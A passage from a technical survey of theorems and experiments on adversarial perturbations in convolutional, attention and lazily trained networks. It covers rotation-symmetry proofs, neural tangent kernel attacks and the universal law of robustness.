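All the gradient-step theorems above concern fully connected networks, in which every neuron has its own weight for every input number. Many image classifiers use convolutional layers instead. A convolutional layer treats its input as n positions with c numbers, called channels, at each. For a 32 by 32 colour photograph, n is 1,024 and c is 3, so the input dimension d = nc is 3,072. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a small window, for example the 27 numbers in 3 by 3 positions, and then applies the activation function. The layer uses the same 27 weights at every position, and the results form one output channel. A layer with 64 output channels has 64 such sets of weights, or 1,728 weights in all. It has 65,536 neurons, one per channel at each position, and a fully connected layer with that many neurons would have about 201 million weights.

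Weight sharing removes much of the independence that the earlier proofs rely on. If two windows contain the same numbers, each channel's neurons at those two positions switch on or off together, so the activations are not all independent, as they are in the proof by Bartlett and colleagues. Union bounds are hard to use for the same reason as in fully connected networks with narrow layers, since a layer has only 64 channels to offset the number of points in a grid in 3,072 dimensions. Montanari and Wu's proof relies on part of the weight matrix staying random once the sums at an input are known. In a convolutional layer, the input's 1,024 windows usually span all 27 dimensions of a filter, so those sums determine all the weights.

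### Rotating the channels

Daniely uses a symmetry that holds despite weight sharing. The same rotation U of c-dimensional space is applied to the c numbers at every position. In a colour photograph, this changes the colours in the same way at every pixel. Convolving the rotated input with a weight matrix W gives the same result as convolving the original input with a rotated version of W. If the weights are Gaussian, the rotated matrix has the same distribution as W. The output of a network with a random first layer therefore has the same distribution for an input as for any of its rotated copies, whatever the later layers do.

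The strongest result, Theorem 3.1, covers odd activations, meaning that σ(−t) = −σ(t), as for tanh. The layers have no biases, the number of input channels is even, and the first layer is convolutional with random weights. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as they are independent of the first layer's weights. For any input x fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), either f(x) is exactly zero or some input within distance

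τ · ‖x‖_sp / √(c − 2)

of x gets a different sign. Here ‖x‖_sp is the spectral norm of the input, the largest singular value of the table with c rows and n columns that holds it.

The proof has four steps.

1. Because of the symmetry, the network's output at x has the same distribution as its output at a randomly rotated copy of x. It is therefore enough to fix a network and show that nearly all rotated copies of x are close to a copy with the other sign.
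2. In a network with odd activations and no biases, f(−x) = −f(x). When c is even, reversing all the channels is itself a rotation, so −x is one of the rotated copies. The copies therefore come in pairs with opposite outputs, and each sign covers half of them, leaving aside outputs of exactly zero.
3. The isoperimetric inequality for rotations limits how far a random rotation can be from a large set. If a set contains a share p of all rotations, the share of rotations farther than ε from it is at most exp(−(c − 2)ε²p²/8). The distance between two rotations is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their matrix entries.
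4. Two rotations at distance ε move x to two points at most ε‖x‖_sp apart. Applying the inequality to each sign with p = 1/2, and setting ε = τ/√(c − 2), gives exp(−τ²/32) for each sign. Adding the two gives the bound in the theorem.

The data-based theorems apply an isoperimetric inequality to the distribution of inputs. Daniely applies one to rotations, which come from the random weights, so the theorem works for any input. It also works at any depth. Very deep ReLU networks can give the same answer for every input, but a network with f(−x) = −f(x) cannot, unless its output is always zero.

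The proof shows that a nearby rotated copy of the input gives an output of the opposite sign, but it does not identify the rotation, and Daniely gives no algorithm for finding it. An attacker could run a gradient method over rotations, but no theorem guarantees that this works.

### ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, only the second step fails, because f(−x) no longer equals −f(x). Theorem 3.2 replaces that step with a proof that f still takes each sign on a fair share of the rotated copies. The theorem assumes a fixed number of convolutional layers with independent Gaussian weights, and it requires the number of channels in the input and in each hidden layer to grow faster than ln d. The vectors at the n positions must also have the same length, which photographs satisfy only after each pixel is normalised.

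Daniely draws about √(ln c) random rotated copies of x and shows that, with high probability, the network's output is positive for some and negative for others. At each position, the vectors of any two copies are far from parallel. The ReLU layers make the copies more alike, following the correlation formula for fully connected networks, except that a convolutional layer first averages the correlations over its window. After a fixed number of layers, the copies are still a constant distance apart. The last layer takes a random weighted sum of each copy's activations, so the outputs are Gaussian and not perfectly correlated. By Sudakov's inequality, the largest output grows with the number of copies, so with enough copies at least one output is positive, and by symmetry at least one is negative. If less than a 1/ln c fraction of all rotated copies gave one of the signs, a sample this small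 would probably miss that sign.

Using p = 1/ln c instead of 1/2 increases the guaranteed distance by a factor of order ln c. Convergence is also extremely slow. The number of copies drawn in the proof is two with 768 channels, and drawing ten would require about 10^43 channels.

### How many channels the bound needs

In Daniely's paper, d is the number of channels, so his bound of order ‖x‖/√d is ‖x‖/√c in the notation used here. As he says, this matches the results for fully connected networks when the input has a single position, because c is then the whole input dimension. With many positions, the bound depends on the directions of the vectors at those positions. If they are all parallel, as in an image of one uniform colour, ‖x‖_sp equals ‖x‖, and the bound is about τ√n for an input of length √d, where d is again the whole input dimension. If the vectors point in many directions, ‖x‖_sp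 is smaller, and the bound is of order τ when there are more channels than positions and τ√(n/c) when there are fewer.

A guarantee for 95% of draws needs τ ≈ 10.9. For a text of 100 words, each represented by 768 numbers, some perturbation 5.3% as long as the input then flips the sign of the network's output if the word vectors point in random directions. If they all point the same way, the guaranteed perturbation is 39% as long as the input. The best possible order, 1/√d, is 0.36% for this input.

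The theorem gives no useful guarantee for images with three colour channels. It requires an even number of channels, and even without that condition the bound would be more than six times the length of the image. A network that is an odd function outputs zero at the zero input, so shrinking any input to zero reaches the decision boundary, and a bound longer than the input adds no information. The bound is weak because, in three dimensions, a set containing half of all rotations need not be close to nearly all the others.

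An exception is a first layer that cuts the image into non-overlapping patches, as in vision transformers. Each patch counts as one position, and all the numbers in it count as channels. A 224 by 224 colour image cut into 16 by 16 patches has 196 positions with 768 channels each. The theorem for odd activations then guarantees a perturbation of 4.2% of the image's length if the patches are as varied as random noise, and 39% in the worst case. Photographs fall between these cases because many of their patches look alike. This regrouping does not work for ordinary convolutions because their windows overlap.

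### One gradient step

Daniely and Mehalel again use a gradient step and reduce the perturbation to the smallest possible order. Their network has a fixed number t of convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer with a single output, all with independent Gaussian weights of the usual variance. Each input coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value. When the number of positions is large enough, one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. If most of the d input coordinates are about 1 in absolute value, the ratio of the step's length to the input's length is of order 1/√d. The ratio is larger for a mostly black image, because its length is much smaller.

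The activation must be zero at zero, and its first and second derivatives must be bounded. At every pair of points r and −r, at least one of the two slopes must also stay above a fixed constant. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, meets all the conditions. The ReLU does not because its slope jumps, and tanh does not because its slope approaches zero at both ends. The 2025 theorems cover both but give no attack, so there is still no proof that a gradient step finds adversarial examples in convolutional networks with these activations.

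The argument has the three parts described above for nearly linear functions. A direct calculation of the output's variance shows that the output is of order 1.

For the lower bound on the gradient, Daniely and Mehalel look at one position at a time. The neurons at a single position belong to different channels, so their weights are independent, and a layer with c′ output channels shrinks the contribution of that position too much with probability at most exp(−0.005c′). These probabilities can be added up over n positions even if the positions are not independent, so c′ only has to be larger than a multiple of ln n.

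The third part is local linearity. If the last convolutional layer has N neurons, the final weights are about 1/√N in size. If, in addition, no convolution stretches any vector by more than a constant factor, the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron is also at most about 1/√N, up to a logarithm. Moving the input by a constant distance changes the neurons' inputs by a vector of constant length. Because the activation is smooth, their slopes also change by a vector of constant length. The gradient changes by sums of products of these slope changes and the small derivatives, so its total change is of order 1/√N, up to logarithms. This holds for all perturbations at once, because the limit on stretching holds for all directions, so the proof needs no grid over the ball around the input.

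### Splitting a convolution into frequencies

The proof therefore depends on the largest singular value of a random convolution, which is the most it can stretch a vector. Written as a matrix, a convolution from 64 to 128 channels on 1,024 positions has 131,072 rows and 65,536 columns, but with 3 by 3 windows it contains only 73,728 different weights. Because these weights repeat across positions, standard results for matrices with independent entries do not apply.

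Daniely and Mehalel wrap the image around at its edges, so every position has the same arrangement of neighbors. They write the input as a sum of waves, one for each of n frequencies, each with a vector of c channel values. A convolution treats all positions alike, so it maps each wave to one of the same frequency and only multiplies its channel vector by a matrix. Written in terms of these waves, the huge matrix splits into 1,024 separate blocks, each with 128 rows and 64 columns, and its largest singular value is the largest singular value of any block.

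Each block is a weighted sum of the Gaussian weight matrices for the different positions in the window, so it is also a Gaussian matrix with independent entries, like the weight matrix of a fully connected layer. With c input and c′ output channels, its largest singular value is about 1 + √(c′/c). The blocks are not independent of each other, but the probability that a given block's largest singular value is much larger than this is exponentially small in c. If c exceeds a multiple of ln n, then with high probability none of the blocks has a much larger singular value.

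Earlier work used nearly the same calculation to study the generalisation of trained networks. *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) shows that, in the scaling used here, a random convolution stretches some vector by more than 1 + √(c′/c) + s with probability at most 2n·exp(−cs²/2). For the layer with 64 and 128 channels, the stretching factor therefore exceeds 3.4 with probability at most about 3 in 100 billion. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019) derives a bound of this kind from Fourier blocks.

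In the adversarial theorem, the number of channels may at most double from one layer to the next, and it may fall as long as it stays above the multiple of ln n. The theorem needs only the upper bound on the singular values. Daniely and Mehalel also prove a lower bound, which requires each layer to have at most 1/20,000 as many output channels as input channels.

### Comparison with networks people use

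ResNet-18 increases the number of channels from 3 to 64 in its first layer, and later to 128, 256 and 512. The later steps satisfy the doubling rule, but the first far exceeds it. ResNet-18 also reduces the number of positions, whereas the 2026 theorem assumes it is the same in every layer.

The restriction on the first layer is probably an artifact of the proof. By the 2018 bound, a convolution from 3 to 64 channels on 1,024 positions stretches no vector by more than a factor of 8.5 in 99% of draws. With three input channels, this factor grows only logarithmically with the number of positions if the number of output channels also grows logarithmically. The derivative with respect to each neuron shrinks like 1/√N, so the gradient should barely change near the input when the image is large. The constant ℓ2 distances in De Palma and colleagues' attacks on untrained networks, which also used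 three-channel images, support this.

The constants are again far from practical. For two convolutional layers and 1,024 positions, the bound on the gradient is guaranteed to hold with at least 99% probability only if every layer has at least about 2,600 channels. Even with a single convolutional layer and a smoothed ReLU, ln(1 + e^t) − ln 2, the proof guarantees a gradient length of only 0.0007, although the typical length is about 0.5. The step can therefore be as long as 29,500, which is shorter than the input only when d exceeds about 870 million. The proof that the network is nearly linear over a step that long requires more than 10^31 neurons in the convolutional layer.

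### Attention layers

Daniely states his main argument for any random function whose distribution does not change under rotations and that takes each sign on a sizable fraction of the rotated copies of an input. This covers more than convolutional networks. One example is the self-attention layer, the central part of a transformer, in which each token (roughly, a word) receives a weighted average of transformed versions of all the tokens' vectors. The weights come from products between pairs of vectors, which a softmax converts into positive numbers that add up to one. If every vector changes sign, the products stay the same and the averages change sign, so the layer is odd. If the weight matrices are random Gaussian, rotating all the vectors together does not change the distribution of the layer's output.

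It follows that a random attention layer has adversarial perturbations of the same size as a convolutional one, provided that the later layers are odd and independent of it. For 100 words, each represented by 768 numbers and pointing in a random direction, the 5.3% figure still holds. Daniely does not state this result, and it does not cover a whole transformer. Most transformers contain ReLU-like layers and information about word order, which break the symmetry between x and −x. To extend the result to them, someone would first have to prove that both answers are common among the rotated copies.

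Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, measured how much the output vector of a random layer can change when an attacker moves one of n word vectors by up to its own length. For a fully connected layer, the largest relative change is of order 1/√n. For an attention layer, it stays above a constant independent of n, provided n is at most of order c/ln⁴c. The attacker changes the word in a direction that gives it large products with many other words. The softmax then moves nearly all of those words' attention to the changed word, which completely changes their output vectors.

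Bombari and Mondelli consider their condition on the text length mild and give the example of the language model BERT-Base, which has 512 words and 768 channels. But c/ln⁴c is about 0.4 at c = 768, so the theorem covers texts this long only if its unspecified constant is large. Their simulations are better evidence for ordinary sizes. The relative change stayed above 1 as the text grew, but it seemed to fall when they replaced the softmax with a ReLU. In the trained BERT-Base, changing one word vector in a text of about 200 words, in a direction chosen to attract attention, strongly altered the representations after the first layer, and the change grew in deeper layers.

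This result concerns the whole output vector and does not show that a classifier's answer flips. A fully connected layer has low word sensitivity, yet a much shorter perturbation flips the sign of a random network built on it. The perturbation in the attention result is also longer. It is about 1/√n of the input's length, or 10% for 100 words, while the order 1/√d suggests 0.36%.

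## Wide networks whose weights barely move in training

Training makes a network's weights depend on its data, but a very wide network can fit its training images while every neuron's weights stay close to their random starting values. Theorists call this lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that lazily trained networks can still be fooled by small adversarial perturbations, as random networks can.

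### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

Suppose that only the hidden weights of Bubeck and colleagues' network, which has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, are trained, and that training has to raise the output at one input x by 1. About half of the neurons are active at x, and moving each one's weight vector by 2/√(md) along x or against it is enough. With d = 784 and m = 100,000, that distance is 0.0002, while a neuron's weight vector has length about 1. Hardly any neuron switches on or off during such a move, so the output is nearly linear in the weights, although it is not linear in the input.

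The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. At each input, the output has a gradient with respect to the weights, and the kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of these gradients at x and x′. For the network above, when it is very wide,

K(x, x′) = (1/2 − θ/(2π)) · (x·x′),

where θ is the angle between the inputs in radians. A step on x′ that raises the output there by 1 raises it by 1/3 at an input of the same length 60° away, and by nothing at an input at right angles.

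In the limit of infinite width, the kernel does not depend on the random draw of the initial weights. If the weights are suitably scaled and the training steps are small, it also stays constant during training. For a squared-error loss, a formula then gives the trained network's average output from the kernel and the training data.

This makes lazy training one of the few settings in which researchers can prove that a network fits its data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the usual argument. If the kernel matrix of the training inputs is positive definite at the start, the training error falls at a rate set by the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. In a wide enough network, the error is then gone before the weights have moved far enough to change the kernel much. Similar arguments bound the error on new data. Wang and colleagues call lazy training the dominant framework in deep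 learning theory, and they set out to show that its guarantees do not include robustness.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Wang and colleagues covers every network in which each neuron's weight vector ends up within C₀/√(md) of its random initial value, where C₀ is a constant. If an input of length √d is fixed before the initial weights are drawn, then with probability at least 1 − γ, one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output for every such network. The width m must be at least d^2.4 and at least a constant times ln(1/γ), and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24).

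The theorem covers all the allowed networks at once, so training may use the input, its label and the initial weights in any way. It therefore applies to any training algorithm, including adversarial training, and to training images, which the theorems on random networks do not cover. Since the sign of the network's output differs before and after the step, the network must be wrong about one of the two points. Wang and colleagues conclude that every allowed network is wrong on at least 90% of inputs once an attacker may move them by a distance of order 1, up to a logarithmic factor. For any distribution of inputs of length √d, this holds with probability at least 1 − 10γ over the draw of the initial weights.

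The result also holds for networks outside the allowed range if their weights are a positive multiple of weights inside it, because this rescaling does not change the network's answers.

At d = 784, the width must be at least about 8.8 million neurons. If the unspecified constant in the upper limit is 1, the upper limit is about 140, and no width satisfies both limits until d exceeds about 3 million. Wang and colleagues leave open the case of networks with more hidden layers.

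### Why the perturbations survive training

Suppose training moves each neuron's weight vector by at most V/√(md), where V plays the role of C₀. The input has length √d, so each neuron's weighted sum changes by at most V/√m. The output adds up m neurons with weights of size 1/√m, so it changes by at most V.

Training changes the gradient in two ways. The weight vectors move, which changes it by at most V/√d. Some neurons also switch on or off, but only those whose initial weighted sum was within V/√m of zero, which is a fraction of about 0.8V/√m of the neurons. These neurons depend only on the initial weights, so counting them once covers every network that training could produce.

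Wang and colleagues conclude that switching changes the gradient by about √(0.8V)/m^(1/4). Their proof assumes that which neurons switch is independent of the rest of the weights, but training could switch exactly the neurons whose weight vectors point in similar directions. Allowing for the worst choice adds about 0.8V/√d to the change, so their conclusion still holds. For d = 784 and m = 100,000, the largest possible changes at a fixed input are as follows.

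| | V = 1 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the output | 1 | 10 |
| Change in the gradient from moved weights | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Change in the gradient from neurons that switch | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Before training, the output and the gradient are both about 0.71 in size. With V = 1, the gradient stays nearly the same. With V = 10, the bounds don't rule out a zero gradient at this dimension, and the guarantee holds only for larger d and m.

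The proof also needs the trained network to be locally linear. At points near the input, the trained network's gradient is close to the random network's, and Bubeck and colleagues had already shown that the random network's gradient barely changes between the input and nearby points. To cover all nearby points at once, Wang and colleagues use a grid as before. The lower limit of d^2.4 on the width m comes from this step, because the union bound works only if √m is larger than about d ln(md).

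A gradient step then has to cancel an output of size at most about 0.71|Z| + V, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The gradient has length about 0.71, so the step has length at most about |Z| + 1.4V, which is of order 1 + V. For constant V, this is still a fraction of order 1/√d of the input's length.

The published constants are again loose. For C₀ of at least 1, the bound on how much the gradient varies near the input contains the term 327C₀²/d^(1/4). Even with C₀ = 1, this term is less than half the gradient's typical length only when d exceeds about 700 billion. The term also limits the proof to C₀ well below d^(1/8), whereas the simpler bounds at a fixed input suggest that the argument should work for V well below √d.

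### Experiments on zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 12,665 MNIST images for training and 2,115 for testing. The images ranged from 5 by 5 to 28 by 28 pixels. Training stopped as soon as any neuron's weights left the allowed range, with C₀ between 10 and 40, and every network still had a test error below 1%. For each test image, they searched along the gradient for the smallest step that changed the network's classification.

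The ratio of this step to the input's length shrank like 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. The ratio grew with C₀, because a larger range let training increase the output more than the gradient. The trend appeared at widths far below the 8.8 million neurons that the theorem requires for full-size images.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, and after each step they moved any neuron that had left the allowed range back to the edge of that range. They attacked the trained networks with many gradient steps instead of one. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, the networks resisted short perturbations, but accuracy under attack dropped sharply to zero once the perturbation's length passed about 5, at every image size. A length of 5 is 18% of the input's length for full-size images but 100% for 5 by 5 images, so the perturbation is small relative to the input only at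 the larger sizes.

They then fixed the image size at 784 pixels and the perturbation at 20% of the input's length, and varied the range C₀. Accuracy under attack was zero when C₀ was small. Once C₀ exceeded about 25, adversarial training produced networks that resisted every attack of this size.

### When the data force larger movements

The theorem treats C₀ as a constant, but the training data determine how far the neurons have to move. Suppose n training inputs are all at right angles to each other, and training has to change the output at each of them by 1. As long as the network stays nearly linear in its weights, V must be at least √(2n). With n = d/2, or 392 for the handwritten digit, V is at least √d. The bound on the flipping step is then at least of the same order as the input's length, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a small step is enough.

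Real images of one class resemble each other, so a single change to the weights can raise the output on many of them. V can then stay small no matter how many images there are, as in the zeros-and-ones experiments.

The bound does fail at V = √d, as the earlier example of two classes clustered near opposite points p and −p shows. Moving each neuron a distance of 1/√m along p or against it, depending on the sign of its output weight, gives V = √d and adds about half of a linear classifier along p to the random function. At d = 784, the output at p is then about 14, while the random part is still about 0.71. The gradient has length about 0.87, so a linear prediction puts the boundary at a distance of 16, or 58% of the input's length. The slope of the random part is at most a constant everywhere, so the true distance is also a fixed share of the input's length in any dimension.

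In a network of 100,000 neurons, each weight vector has moved by 0.3% of its length and about 4% of the neurons have switched at p. The kernel has therefore barely changed, and the training was lazy by the usual definition. Lazy training conflicts with robustness only if V stays far below √d, which is a stronger condition than a nearly constant kernel.

This may also explain the threshold in the second experiment. Wang and colleagues interpret the change at C₀ ≈ 25 as consistent with their theorem, in which C₀ is a constant. But they varied the range at only one input dimension, 784, where √d is 28, so the experiment cannot show whether the threshold is constant or grows like √d. The two-cluster example suggests that it grows.

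Gao and colleagues proved in 2019 that adversarial training of wide networks gets close to the best robust training error available near the initial weights, assuming a robust network exists there. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption may be false. Their theorem rules out robust networks within a constant C₀, but not within a range that grows like √d.

### Attacks computed from the kernel alone

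In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the random initial weights make the network fragile, and a network with different initial weights would need a different perturbation. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied the part of a lazily trained network that comes from the data and is the same for every draw of the initial weights.

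To construct their attack, they differentiate the formula for the output of an infinitely wide trained network with respect to the input, then move every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the derivative. The attacker needs the training data and the network's architecture, but not its weights, and can compute the attack before anyone trains the network.

To test it, Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 neurons on the ten MNIST digits and on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and airplanes. They used small training steps and 100,000 passes through the data. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10.

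Throughout training, the gradients of the real networks pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the formula. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks, and both eventually drove it to 0%. Networks with different random starts had nearly the same gradients, which explains why a perturbation made for one also fools another.

Tsilivis and Kempe drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and subtracted each network's initial output before comparing the network with the kernel. These choices remove most of the random function that causes the fragility in Wang and colleagues' theorem. The networks were still fragile, so something besides random initial weights must also cause fragility. Theorems on kernel models fitted to data address this other cause.

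Tsilivis and Kempe also used the kernel to split a trained network's prediction into parts, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Training fits the parts with the largest eigenvalues first, and these tended to stay accurate under attack. Many later parts also predicted the label, but lost their accuracy when an attacker changed the pixels slightly. This would explain why networks become more accurate and less robust as training goes on. Keeping only the most robust parts gave some robustness on cars and airplanes, but on the ten digits it did not produce a classifier that was both useful and robust.

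### How the kernel changes in ordinary and adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the kernel in networks that do not train lazily. They trained a network with six convolutional layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes for 200 epochs, once normally and once adversarially. They measured the difference between two kernels as one minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices, which ignores their scale.

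Under both kinds of training, the kernel's direction changed quickly at first and then more slowly. With adversarial training, the kernel moved farther from its initial state but settled much sooner, after a few passes through the training data. With ordinary training, it kept growing and became orders of magnitude larger than the adversarially trained kernel. Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel in its 20 largest eigenvalues, whose components tend to be the robust ones.

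They then froze the kernel at the start, or after 25 or 50 passes, and continued adversarial training in the resulting linear model. This still improved the network, but less than full training did, and the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they froze the kernel.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18, computed on 500 sampled images, over 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under ordinary training and several kinds of adversarial training. In all these cases, the kernel hardly changed from one pass to the next between about the 10th pass and the 100th, when they cut the learning rate. They call this the lazy phase.

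In this phase, a network's weights stay close to the values they reached after ten passes. The theorem of Wang and colleagues requires them to stay close to their random starting values, but the kernel has already changed a great deal by the tenth pass.

### How lazy practical training is

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disputed that the kernel settles early, finding that it kept changing through most of training. The two results can both be true, because very small changes between consecutive passes can add up over 90 passes. Vyas and colleagues also found that, in realistic settings, the error of real networks fell faster with more data than that of the corresponding kernel models. Letting the kernel first learn from a fixed number of examples did not close the gap.

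Width alone does not make practical networks lazy. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) note that known convergence rates require networks orders of magnitude wider than they are deep. In their experiments, large-width architectures did not show the faster optimisation, reliable uncertainty estimates and improved continual learning that kernel theory predicts.

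Other choices matter as much as width. According to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), the kernel stays constant only under a scaling of the weights that practitioners rarely use. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, found that whether a fully connected network follows the theory depends on its depth and the size of its initial weights. In deep networks whose gradients grew from layer to layer, the kernel was random at the start and changed a lot in training. When the gradients shrank instead, the networks were lazy but quickly became impossible to train as the depth increased.

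Work from 2025 and 2026 treats lazy training as a special case that practitioners avoid. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) associates it with large initial weights and describes it as undesirable in practice. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) discusses two ways to avoid it. A large learning rate can push a network through an unstable early phase that changes its kernel. A scaling called the maximal update parameterization makes even an infinitely wide network change its internal representations during training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) regards such changes in representation as characteristic of practical deep networks, and a fixed kernel cannot describe them.

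*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also calls networks that are linear in their weights unrealistic in a few critical ways, but it cites recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. Fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by earlier training, so the theorem's assumption of a random start does not hold. The bounds on how much small weight changes can alter the output and the gradient might still apply. If so, a model that was fragile before such fine-tuning would probably remain fragile afterwards, but the bounds do not establish whether it was fragile to begin with.

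## Regression with random features and neural tangent kernels

Wang and colleagues traced the fragility of lazily trained networks to their random initial function. Two simpler models, random features regression and neural tangent kernel regression, isolate what training adds to fit the data because their output starts at zero. Both are linear in their trainable weights, so the trained model has an exact formula.

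Random-features regression models a wide network in which only the last layer learns. The k hidden neurons keep their random weight vectors w₁, …, w_k, and training chooses the output weights θ₁, …, θ_k in

f(x) = θ₁φ(w₁·x) + … + θ_kφ(w_k·x),

where φ is the activation function. NTK regression models lazy training of the hidden layer. If a neuron's weight vector moves by a small vector a, its output changes by about φ′(w·x)(a·x). The model adds up these changes over all neurons and treats the vectors a as its trainable weights, so it has d parameters per neuron instead of one.

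When there are more parameters than training points, gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest weights that reproduce all n training labels. The output at a new input z is then

f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + α_nK(z, x_n).

The kernel K(z, x) measures the similarity between the hidden features of z and x, and the coefficients α solve n linear equations that make f match the labels. Since f is linear in the labels, any noise in them adds a term to both f and its gradient.

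### The universal law of robustness

A model needs about n parameters to fit n arbitrary labels. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectures that a two-layer network needs d times as many to fit them smoothly, where d is the input dimension. In its simulations, the steepest slope times the input's length stayed roughly constant as d grew for networks with n neurons, but grew roughly like √d for networks with 10n/d neurons, barely enough to fit the data.

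Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model. It makes three assumptions:

- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ² > 0.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function without steep slopes is close to its mean at nearly all inputs, as for points spread evenly over a sphere. A mixture of such distributions also qualifies.
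- The model has p parameters, whose sizes are at most polynomial in n and d, and its output depends smoothly on them.

With high probability, every such model with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε then has a Lipschitz constant of at least

(ε/σ) · √(n/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Bubeck and Sellke use inputs of length about 1, for which the bound is √d times as large.

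To resist perturbations up to a constant fraction of the input's norm, √d, a model needs a Lipschitz constant of about 1/√d. The bound allows this only if p is at least about nd. At p = n, the bound is about 1, and a random network's gradient norm is also of order 1.

The proof first considers a single function f with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are random signs. By isoperimetry, f cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1, so at least one of the two has probability at most about exp(−1/L²). Each label occurs at roughly half of the training points, so f fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−n/L²). A model with p bounded parameters behaves like a list of about e^p functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about n/L².

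Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in a calculation that they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% near 3 million. For the 14 million photographs in ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained robustly on ImageNet by 2021 had at most about 1 billion. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law relates the training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

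The law gives only a necessary condition. Bubeck and Sellke add up n bumps, each centred on a training input and as high as its label, to show that about nd parameters can be enough. In high dimension the training inputs are so far apart that the bumps can be wide and gentle without overlapping. This function needs n(d + 1) parameters, but it is useless for prediction because it outputs zero on nearly every new input, since these fall outside the bumps. The law also leaves open whether training would find a smooth solution.

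The law concerns a function's steepest slope anywhere, while an attacker starts from a typical input. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small mean squared gradient, since all its steep parts can lie close to the training inputs. The bound also does not apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise, such as one whose training stops once the error reaches σ².

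Later papers relax several of the conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law needs some limit for networks with three or more layers. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other input distributions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to models with several outputs and to dependent data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of order nd for classifiers.

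### Random features are fragile at any width

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, asked when having about nd parameters is also sufficient. They measure the sensitivity of a model at a new input z,

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖.

To first order, moving z by a fraction δ of its length changes the output by at most δ·S(z). The labels are of order 1, so Bombari and colleagues call a model robust if S stays bounded as d grows. S is about √d for a random linear classifier. At d = 784, that is 28, compared with about 20 for a wide random ReLU network with one hidden layer.

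Their Theorem 1 concerns random features with noisy labels. The inputs have length √d and mean zero, and satisfy isoperimetry. The activation must be smooth, like tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and its average slope E[φ′(X)] must be nonzero for a standard Gaussian X. The width k must grow faster than both n and d, and n must grow more slowly than d^1.5, in each case by logarithmic factors. With high probability, S(z) is then at least of order n^(1/6).

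This bound does not depend on k, so a model with far more than nd parameters is still fragile. When n ≥ d, the proof gives a sharper bound of order d/√n. This is √d at n = d, as for a random network, and falls to d^(1/4) as n approaches d^1.5. For MNIST, where d = 784, these values are 28 and 5.3, ignoring constants, and d^1.5 is about 22,000. The full training set is larger than that, and Bombari and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to n above d^1.5.

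The argument begins with the gradient of f at z, which is a matrix A(z) times the vector of labels. The label noise is independent of everything else, so it contributes a vector whose length is about the noise's standard deviation times the Frobenius norm of A(z). The true signal is very unlikely to cancel this vector.

To estimate A(z), Bombari and colleagues separate the new input from the training data. The new input enters only through what they call the interaction matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in z affects its similarity to each training input. Its size is about

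E[φ′(X)]² · k√(n/d).

The rest of A(z) is the inverse of the training data's kernel matrix, and the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is of order kn/d when n is at least d. The factor k cancels in the ratio, so A(z) has size at least of order √(d/n) at any width. Multiplying by the length of z gives d/√n.
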